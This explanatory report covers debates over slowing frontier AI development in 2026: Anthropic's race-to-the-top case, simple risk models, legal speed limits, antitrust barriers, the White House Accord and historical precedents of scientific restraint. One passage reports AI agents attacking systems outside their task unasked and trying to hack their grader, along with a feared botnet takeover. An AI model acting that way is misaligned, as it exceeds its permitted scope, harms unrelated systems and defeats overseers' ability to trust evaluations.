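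Karnofsky's reasons were that he had come to think the higher security standards were out of reach and that he did not want Anthropic to stop while others continued. Anthropic's decision in January about whether to extend its delay will be a useful test. If its security work is unfinished and a rival has released a stronger model by then, waiting longer would be expensive, so a company that had made its promises in bad faith would be unlikely to do it.

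## Does it help if careful developers slow down, alone or together?

A careful developer that slows down alone can delay the most capable AI by no more than its lead over the next company. Companies that slow down together can gain more time, but the leading American ones have so far agreed only on outside checks, not on how fast to develop AI. A more basic question is whether a careful company should be racing at all.

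### The case for staying in the race

Leading companies encounter new dangers first because they have the newest models to study. They can publish safety techniques for others to adopt, and customers and recruits may come to expect the same precautions from rivals. A careful company in the lead also keeps a careless one from leading. Amodei says Anthropic's founders hoped to lower the risk from the whole industry in these ways, compared with a world without the company.

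He calls this the race to the top, and says it works by example, to some extent even for a company that is behind. He says it doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei also thinks that stopping would be a mistake because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic similarly argues that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms for AI. This is a good reason for some American company to stay at the front, but a weaker reason for any particular one, since OpenAI and Google would still be ahead of Moonshot if Anthropic left.

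### What staying costs

Amodei concedes that a company sets a stronger example when it leads, but also speeds up the field. A better model gives rivals something to distil and a reason to hurry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company racing towards superintelligence to set an example pushes its rivals to compete on superintelligence as well as on safety standards. He considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks rivals that copy them will speed up a lot while becoming only a little safer.

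Every competitor can also use the same reasoning. Suppose three companies each believe they are 10 percentage points less likely than the others to cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-three chance of leading. Each calculates that taking part lowers the risk by about 3.3 points, so each stays, even if it knows that its presence adds 2 points by making the others hurry. If the three are equally careful, nobody's presence lowers the risk, and the race is 4 points more dangerous than if only one had entered.

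A rival may slow down when it is under less pressure. In the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the average chance of disaster with n teams is n/(n + 1) when every team's capabilities are public and enmity is strongest. When one team leaves, the chance falls from 83% to 80% in a race of five, and from 75% to 67% in a race of three. But the model assumes that no team is inherently more careful than the others, so these figures leave out any benefit from having a careful team in front.

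### When staying lowers the risk

A simple calculation can include both effects. Suppose the danger comes from whichever developer leads. The risk of catastrophe is r if the careful developer leads and r + g if a rival does. If the careful developer leaves the race, a rival is certain to lead, so the risk is r + g.

If it stays, it has a chance L of leading, and its presence adds a to the risk whoever leads. The risk is then:

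L(r + a) + (1 − L)(r + g + a) = r + g + a − L × g

Staying therefore lowers the risk only if L × g is greater than a.

Suppose a careful developer has a risk of 10%, its rivals have a risk of 20%, and it has an even chance of leading. Then L is 0.5 and g is 10 points, so the break-even value of a is 5 points. If the developer leaves, the risk is 20%. If it stays, the risk falls to 18% when it adds 3 points and rises to 23% when it adds 8.

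| Chance of leading (L) | Extra risk from rivals (g) | Staying helps only if it adds less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 points | 5 points |
| 0.5 | 2 points | 1 point |
| 0.2 | 10 points | 2 points |
| 0.2 | 2 points | 0.4 points |

The formula leaves out the race to the top, in which rivals copy some of the careful developer's precautions. If copying lowers the rivals' own risk by t, staying helps when L × g + (1 − L) × t is greater than a. With t at 4 points, the break-even value of a in the first row rises from 5 points to 7.

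Mowshowitz notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place. If the careful developer dropped back until its chance of leading was 0.1, and rivals still copied it just as much, its presence would be worth 4.6 points instead of 7. Dropping back would be better if it reduced the harm from speeding up the field by more than 2.4 points. Amodei thinks rivals copy a follower less, which would raise the 2.4-point threshold.

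All of this assumes that only the leading developer is dangerous, which is more plausible for AI that seizes control than for AI that helps people make biological weapons. When any careless developer could cause the harm, the case for a careful developer has to rest on what it teaches others or the defences it builds.

### Estimating the three numbers

Anthropic's chance of leading is the easiest to estimate. Its model ranked first in mid-November, just ahead of OpenAI's, so a value near 0.5 is defensible today. But the estimate should be for when models become dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, and the rankings change every few months.

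The right value for g depends on who would lead instead. If Anthropic closed, OpenAI would probably lead, and it scored less than half a grade below Anthropic in the AI Safety Index. The gap between Anthropic and xAI is five times as large, but xAI is not the likely successor. Nobody can convert these scores into chances of catastrophe, but the narrow gap with OpenAI suggests that g could be small. Anthropic's safety staff might narrow the gap further by joining the new leader. A company is also badly placed to judge how much more careful it is than its competitors.

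The variable a is the hardest to estimate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, which speeds up its work. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with this help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). These findings are about Anthropic's own speed, so they don't show how much slower OpenAI and Google would go without Anthropic.

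In Gan's illustrative scenario, each month gained lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1.4 percentage points on average. At that rate, a careful developer would add 1 point of risk by bringing dangerous AI forward by about three weeks, and 5 points by bringing it forward by less than four months. Each month would matter less if the starting risk were lower than Gan assumed.

If g is as small as the index scores suggest, the chance of leading does little to justify Anthropic's place in the race, and the case for staying rests mostly on its influence over other developers. The spread of safety frameworks showed that this influence is real, but it would be worth more if the companies had kept their promises to pause. The case for staying is much stronger for a company whose departure would leave a reckless developer in the lead.

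### How much time a slowdown can buy

A company can also keep competing but go more slowly. If it is one month ahead and stops for a year, the next company takes the lead after a month, and the careful company is behind for the other eleven. The stop delays the world's most capable model by at most a month.

A company that delays alone may still improve its own safety. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has used its current delay to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. We can't tell much from that number about how serious the issues were, but making a model harder to steal reduces the danger from anyone who might have stolen it.

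If all the American developers slowed down together, they could gain about as much time as their lead over the best Chinese models, which is three to eight months on most measures. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability, which he thinks could greatly reduce the risk. American companies could get close to that only if Chinese developers slowed too. They might slow somewhat without any agreement, because they would have fewer new American models to distil, and Amodei wants to keep restricting their supply of chips.

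Time is useful only if researchers can do something with it. Amodei says he saw little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to doing psychology experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. This is a reasonable argument for delaying a slowdown until models are worth studying, but it doesn't establish when waiting becomes more dangerous than slowing down.

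### From a statement to a plan

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked for tools that would give the world the option of gaining time to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight, without committing anyone to a slowdown. Fortune (2026) soon reported more than 1,200 signatures. Matthew Rahtz, who works on evaluations at Google, said the recent pace of AI progress had shocked him even after three years of measuring what AI can do.

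In September, Amodei went further and wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. One of his two reasons was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. He said this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer.

The other was an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents attacked systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was minimal. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Because milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic, he asked every developer to act as if this one had happened at its own company.

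His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order.

| Step | Who has to act | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators with employee-like access | Each company, by itself if necessary | Anthropic has begun working with them |
| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Companies in democracies, with government support | Some shared checks, but no common limit |
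| Coordination with authoritarian governments | The United States, China and others | Steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents |

Embedded evaluators come first because they would let companies check one another's promises. As in a stag hunt, each company will hold back only if it trusts the others to hold back too. Rivals have little reason to take a company's word for this, but they might believe an outsider who works in its offices every day.

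Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, both supported Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Altman said that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*). Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called the agreement rare but noted that other forces were still pushing for faster development.

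Anthropic has since done the most to slow down. It postponed its next training run, delayed the full internal use of one frontier model, and recently paused the general release of new ones. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed common limits in November, but OpenAI also moved from GPT-6 Astra in October to GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. Musk's company has joined the White House agreement described below, which does not limit how fast it develops AI. A company that endorses a joint slowdown doesn't have to change anything until its rivals accept, so these later decisions are better evidence of what each company wants.

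### Putting a speed limit into law

Amodei's second essay, in November, outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with the law. Mowshowitz, who finds the plan too weak overall, strongly agrees with him on both points.

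The speed limit would legally require the waiting period that Anthropic is trying. To see how much this might slow things down, suppose the next model takes 90 days to build with the old model's help, and the new model would speed up the remaining work as soon as the company was allowed to use it.

| How much the new model speeds up research | Days to build the next model with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
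|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 72 | 75 | 84 | 90 |
| 2 times | 45 | 52 | 75 | 90 |
| 10 times | 9 | 22 | 63 | 90 |

Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would have little effect while each model was only slightly better at research than the last, but it would more than double the time needed to develop the next model if a new model worked ten times as fast. This supports Amodei's claim that even a short wait helps to stop progress from accelerating out of control, although the 60 to 90 days he recommended would help far more.

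The same example shows why a company would struggle to keep to such a rule alone. With a tenfold speed-up, a rival that did not wait would have its next model in 9 days, while the careful company would take 22. Waiting puts a careful developer at the greatest disadvantage when the rule is most needed, so a voluntary version is likely to fail then.

### Too weak, or too convenient?

Mowshowitz objects mainly to the belief behind the plan, Amodei's view that developers can make the risks very small by working carefully and somewhat more slowly. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he thinks Amodei asserts without argument that this will remain true. If nobody yet knows how to control AI much more capable than people, a few extra months of careful work may not be enough, and developers would need to stop until somebody did.

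Other critics doubt there is much reason to slow down. Scientific American reports that sceptics see Anthropic's warnings as a business strategy. It quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who accuses the big companies of joining a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. METR's finding that AI nearly doubled the pace of improvement at Anthropic makes the accusation of hype harder to defend. Anthropic may still profit from the warnings, whether or not they are true.

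Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei is sincere but thinks his concern comes second to commercial ambition. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and it went ahead with its public share sale. Karpf argues that all the proposals would benefit Anthropic, because the government would make Anthropic's competitors adopt tests and audits that it already has.

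David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, had made a similar charge in August, accusing Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones, often by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training cost. Anthropic's preferred form of pacing, according to a post in The Code/X Archive, would likewise restrain only the very best models and leave alone the companies that are catching up.

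This is a good defence against the charge of shutting out small competitors, but it does not fully answer Karpf, since a company in first place can gain from a rule that also binds the company in second. It also creates a safety problem, because if the leaders slow down and the followers do not, the gap closes and the most capable models may come from developers with fewer safeguards. A pacing rule would have to cover each follower by the time it caught up.

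Karpf's criticism of embedded evaluators is more practical. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it. He argues that evaluators paid by Anthropic's backers would not be independent, and that evaluators who earned a fifth of what the Anthropic staff beside them earned would eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to expose. He also quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

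METR's critical review in October is some evidence against this, but METR could not have delayed a release, and Anthropic could stop inviting it. A law could fix both weaknesses by guaranteeing evaluators' access and pay and giving a regulator the power to act on their findings. Amodei has asked governments to require embedded evaluators, so he and Karpf are closer on this than Karpf's comparison with Enron suggests.

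### Why competition law gets in the way

American antitrust law exists to stop competitors from making agreements that harm customers. Its main statute, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se", so companies cannot defend them by pointing to good effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

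A joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output, since rivals would be agreeing to hold back better products. Even under the rule of reason, safety may be a poor defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids led to dangerous work. The Court held that companies and professions subject to antitrust law cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and AI developers would be making a very similar argument. Customers who lost out could sue for three times their losses.

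Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of such cases may deter even useful cooperation, such as joint testing or sharing information about dangers. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a coordinated pause as the most acute form of the problem. It cites a leading developer that expects to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably do the same. A company can lawfully pause alone, but lawyers may object once it starts arranging for rivals to pause too. Amodei acknowledges that some useful coordination is "legally challenging" and needs government support.

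Another article in Lawfare suggests that Congress could create safe harbours for cooperation on safety, perhaps modelled on the exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. It also suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, could announce that they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason.

New guidance would help with joint research more than with a pause, because it would not bind the courts or stop customers from suing. A pause would need an exemption from Congress or, better still, a law that set the limit itself, so that companies would not need an agreement with one another. Letting the leading companies decide together how fast to go is dangerous, because they could use a safety agreement to protect their profits. An exemption would be safer if it expired after a fixed time and let an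 outside body set the limits.

### The White House Accord

The American government has so far chosen a looser arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord as voluntary. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", so the Accord is not limited to systems more capable than people.

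Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists four layers in the Accord: controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by the company's board. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the government's AI task force met the six companies.

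| What each company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Have minimum standards for internal controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Arrange reviews by its board | January 2027 |

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the January dates for control standards and board reviews, and Reuters gives 31 January for the standards. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the Accord non-binding. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline. A company that breaks this "morally binding" commitment therefore risks only its reputation, though Congress may later turn the terms into law.

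Amodei welcomed the Accord for promoting steps similar to his embedded evaluators across the industry. An auditor may be a much weaker check than an embedded evaluator if it only inspects finished models and can't watch training as it happens. Each company also hires its own auditor, the arrangement that worried Karpf. Even so, any competent outside auditor could be a considerable improvement for a company such as SpaceX, whose AI developer got an F in the AI Safety Index.

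The Accord does not slow anyone down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies have not agreed to limit what they build, so the Accord raises fewer antitrust problems than a pause would, but it also gives safety researchers no extra time. It leaves out every developer in China, as well as Amazon, which released its own open-weight model two days before the companies agreed on their deadlines.

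## How well have scientists restrained dangerous research in other fields?

The White House Accord leaves AI companies to police themselves. Physicists and biologists have tried this too, and their restraint held best when someone controlled something every researcher needed, such as journal space or research grants.

### Keeping nuclear fission secret

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began worrying in 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his ideas unworkable and disliked secrecy on principle. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard tried again in 1939, after scientists discovered that neutrons could split uranium.

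A bomb might be possible if splitting uranium released enough new neutrons. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep work on this question secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that the danger was real.

On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research, that physicists might need to stop publishing and that he would cable if they agreed to stop. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot, mentioning his uranium experiments but not secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so in March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

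Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing. Fermi reluctantly accepted the majority view in their group and asked the *Physical Review* to delay their papers. Szilard and his friends then sent Paris a detailed plan. Under it, physicists would still submit papers to establish who discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

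Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and a rival team in Washington promised to withhold its future papers. Niels Bohr went along with it, although he doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that secrecy would work. But Joliot cabled back in April, "my opinion is to publish now."

Joliot believed in open science across borders, but he and his colleagues also had practical reasons. They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, which as far as they knew came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They had also learned that an American news service had reported in February that neutrons came from uranium. That report concerned a different and harmless effect, but it made the secret seem to be out already. The American government's official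 history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (The Smyth Report), also cites an early letter in the *Physical Review* as a reason.

Like a player in a stag hunt, Joliot doubted that the others would cooperate. His refusal ended the plan, and the Columbia group published its results. On 22 April, *Nature* printed a French estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

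### What secrecy achieved in the end

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission. The United States was still neutral, and its government left publication decisions to the physicists. Szilard withheld a paper of his own on reactors and persuaded a few others to do the same. He also suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications, because they had not yet established their reputations.

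In June 1940, two physicists at Berkeley published a step towards making plutonium without noticing its connection to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission. France was falling to the German army, and some physicists who would have opposed such review six months earlier now accepted it. Breit also expected to publish the papers eventually with their original dates, so the writers would not lose credit.

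Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for use in a reactor. Fermi thought it absurd to keep this secret, but he withheld the result when a senior colleague asked him to. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption incorrectly, gave up on carbon and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

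The lack of publications also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov to secret American work. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb for The New York Review of Books in 1995, writes that Flerov noticed American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. Flerov correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and he wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet one. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter.

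Spies probably did more than Flerov's inference to prompt the Soviet bomb project. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway explains that a British report calling a bomb feasible reached Moscow in October 1941. Nobody acted on it, because the German army was approaching the city and the head of the secret police suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after intelligence arrived about German work, and made it a crash programme only after Hiroshima.

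Soviet physicists had also learned a lot from papers published before the censorship. Two of them used a paper by Peierls to calculate that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) used recent papers, mostly published abroad, to argue for military research on atomic energy.

The physicists' secrecy may have hindered Germany, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from testing a bomb in 1949. The secrecy was never meant to stop the research. Szilard helped start the American government's work on fission while asking his colleagues not to publish. The episode is therefore evidence that scientists can sometimes keep knowledge from a feared rival, but it provides very little evidence about whether they will refrain from dangerous work themselves.

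### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists stopped some of their own experiments. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. The course instructor called Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

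By 1973, a newly discovered enzyme had made it much easier to produce recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different sources. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts what followed. Scientists at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers, and the Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974, Berg's committee called on scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment:

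- giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, where their strain did not already have it
- joining DNA from animal viruses to other viral DNA or to plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria

The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 90 Americans and 60 scientists from 12 other countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what to do next. On the third evening, lawyers warned them about lawsuits and government regulation, which made them more determined to reach their own agreement. The next morning they voted to resume most of the work with safeguards matched to the hazard, such as secure laboratories and weakened microbes that could not survive outside them. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson, who had helped to call for the pause.

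The next day, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Full guidelines followed in 1976. Universities that wanted NIH money had to follow them, so the scientists' agreement became enforceable without a new law. *Pathogen Security* credits the scientists' early action with avoiding restrictive legislation. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) adds that private companies complied voluntarily. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes how an organisation of European biologists helped develop guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic.

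Commercial incentives soon strained the rules. Yi (2025) reports in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the pause. Both inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had signed the call for it. In early 1977, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. His colleagues kept working with the clones after discovering the breach, but eventually destroyed them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists racing to clone insulin "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules."

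Boyer's company, Genentech, found a legal way around the guidelines, which were strict about natural human DNA because it might carry unknown dangerous genes. Genentech arranged for chemists to build an artificial insulin gene instead. This may have been safe, but within three years of the pause, commercial competition had led to both a violation of the guidelines and a way to avoid their strictest requirements.

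### A narrow definition of the problem

Critics of the Asilomar conference object to what the scientists left out. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the conference by excluding military uses and the genetic engineering of humans from discussion. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the question of who should control the research, but did not. During the conference, the activist group Science for the People argued in an open letter that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own. In an editorial summarised in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), Shobita Parthasarathy says the conference reinforced the idea that only people with scientific expertise should guide the rules.

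The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible in under four days, but it left serious dangers for others to address. The Soviet Union, which sent scientists to Asilomar, was building up a secret biological weapons programme at the time, and laboratory safety rules could not restrain it.

Others think the scientists worried too much. Distillations magazine quotes Watson calling the moratorium "a silly emotional response". Imperiale and Casadevall agree that the participants greatly overstated the danger of monstrous microbes, but they still consider the episode a success. Fredrickson argues that it is fair to judge the scientists only by what they knew in 1975. Their caution also had fairly small drawbacks. Scheffler (2025) argues that the events around Asilomar enabled the commercial biotechnology industry rather than hindering research.

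### The gene-edited babies

Scientists returned to human genetic engineering 40 years later, when the editing tool CRISPR made it practical to change an embryo's DNA. Children born from edited embryos can pass the changes on to their descendants. According to *Trust in Science*, some leaders of the 1970s pause also took part in the new discussions and cited Asilomar as a precedent. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed.

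In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A third child was born later. He Jiankui had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The fathers had HIV, but clinics could already prevent them from passing it on by washing the sperm, so the editing gave the children little benefit and risked accidental damage to their DNA.

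Several safeguards failed. Chinese guidelines had prohibited such pregnancies since 2003 but carried no serious penalty. A court later found that members of the team had forged ethics documents. A few American scientists knew of the plan, and some advised against it, but none spoke out publicly. *Governing with public engagement* says that one principle biologists took from Asilomar was to proceed openly and let the public review new uses in humans. Nobody had a clear duty to report a colleague who violated this principle.

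In December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. Since March 2021, Chinese criminal law has specifically prohibited implanting edited human embryos, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

He Jiankui's experiment is very close to the unilateralist's curse. He presented his work as help for families affected by HIV, and he may have believed it. Almost every other expert thought the experiment premature, but a single team that disagreed could carry it out.

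### The call not to create mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and life on Earth almost always uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It might then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

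Some of these scientists had hoped to create mirror life themselves. They asked everyone not to try unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe, and asked funders not to pay for attempts. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue, because these cannot reproduce and may be useful as long-lasting medicines. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away.

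The call binds nobody, and governments don't have to follow the worldwide moratorium that UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended as a precaution in 2025. Funders have more direct power, because a laboratory would need many years of grants to build a mirror cell. Scientists' restraint will be seriously tested if the work becomes cheap, or if someone close to succeeding has to give it up.

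### Comparing the cases with AI

| Case | Who could do the work | Cost of entry | Commercial value | Would others notice a violation? | Legal backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy, 1939–40 | A few laboratories | Moderate for experiments, enormous for a bomb | Distant hopes of nuclear power | Yes, in print | None at first, then journal editors' agreement |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–78 | Dozens of laboratories, then more | Low | Small, then large | Often not | NIH funding rules |
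| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | Many laboratories working with clinics | Low | Modest | Not reliably | Weak guidelines, then criminal law |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | Nobody yet | High | Small for whole organisms | Probably, through grants and papers | None in the call itself |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | A small group of companies | Very high | Very large | Yes for releases, not reliably for internal work | Varies by jurisdiction |

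Legal penalties can offset some of the danger of having many capable groups. Suppose one capable group in 1,000 would ignore a consensus against dangerous research. With 10 capable groups, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1%, but with 1,000 groups it is 63%. If the threat of prison cut that share to one in 10,000, the chance with 1,000 groups would fall to about 10%.

Frontier AI is closer to the case with 10 groups. A lone researcher could not secretly train a leading model the way He Jiankui edited embryos. His case is a much better comparison for small groups that alter open-weight models.

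But each frontier AI company has far more to gain from going ahead than the biologists of 1974 had. The biologists paused certain experiments for seven months, when hardly anyone was earning money from such work, while AI companies would have to hold back their main product.

AI developers depend on suppliers, much as American biologists depended on the NIH. Nearly all of them buy or rent advanced chips from a few companies. Unlike the NIH, chip makers and cloud companies earn more money when their customers run more experiments, so a government would probably have to make them turn a customer away.

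When an AI company hides its training methods or limits a powerful model to chosen customers, the closest parallel is the secrecy physicists kept about fission in 1940. AI companies find secrecy easier than Fermi did, because their secrets are also worth money. Unlike the physicists, however, they sell access to their technology, and secrecy is less effective once they do because rivals can train their own models on the outputs.

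Asilomar is an encouraging precedent because experts warned about their own work before any accident. But their uncertainty was easier to resolve than uncertainty about AI. Biologists could study whether the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was likely to become dangerous, and by 1977 they had largely dismissed that fear. Their findings remained useful for later experiments with the same strain. A reassuring test of one AI model is much weaker evidence about a more capable successor, so a pause in AI development has no similar point at which it would naturally end.

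The argument against creating mirror life resembles the argument against building superhuman AI, because either disaster could be permanent and kill the people who caused it. But mirror life is easier to give up, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without making a mirror organism, whereas the skill that lets an AI model repair software also helps it attack software.

Criminal law may deter the next He Jiankui, but his punishment came too late to protect the three children. Punishment afterwards is a very poor remedy for a catastrophe that kills millions, so regulators would have to catch violations of AI rules before they caused harm. They would also need jurisdiction over the violator. The court in Shenzhen could imprison He Jiankui because he worked in China. If he had moved his laboratory to a country with no such law, his critics might have been able only to condemn him.

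## Can one country's laws restrain developers in another?

A government has some power over a foreign developer that needs its country's customers or chips, even though it cannot send inspectors into the developer's laboratory. The European Union relies mainly on the size of its market, and the United States on its control over advanced chips. A 2023 proposal would go further and penalise whole countries whose AI rules are too lax. Such measures can slow a foreign developer or make it accept tests, but they have much less effect on models that a company builds and keeps for itself.

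### Selling to Europeans

Under Article 2, the EU AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the Union, wherever the company is based. A Chinese developer with European customers therefore has the same duties under the Act as a French one.

The European Commission has enforced these rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Office can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order the company to reduce the model's risks. It can also have a model withdrawn from the market. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that the Office can fine a company just for refusing to supply information.

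The AI Act limits fines to €15 million or 3% of annual revenue, whichever is higher. For Z.ai, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $3 million, so the €15 million limit would apply, roughly a sixth of that revenue. Collecting the fine from a company with no property in Europe would be difficult, and the Commission would then have to rely on blocking sales. That works for a closed model, which its developer can switch off for European users, but not for open-weight copies that people have already downloaded.

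A developer that loses access to Europe loses at most what it earns there. A company that made a fifth of its profit in Europe would accept expensive audits to keep it, but it would leave rather than obey a rule that cut its worldwide profit by more than a fifth. The EU can therefore make foreign developers run tests more easily than it can make them pause for a long time. If a company did leave, Europeans would still be exposed to its mistakes, because an AI agent can attack a European computer from anywhere.

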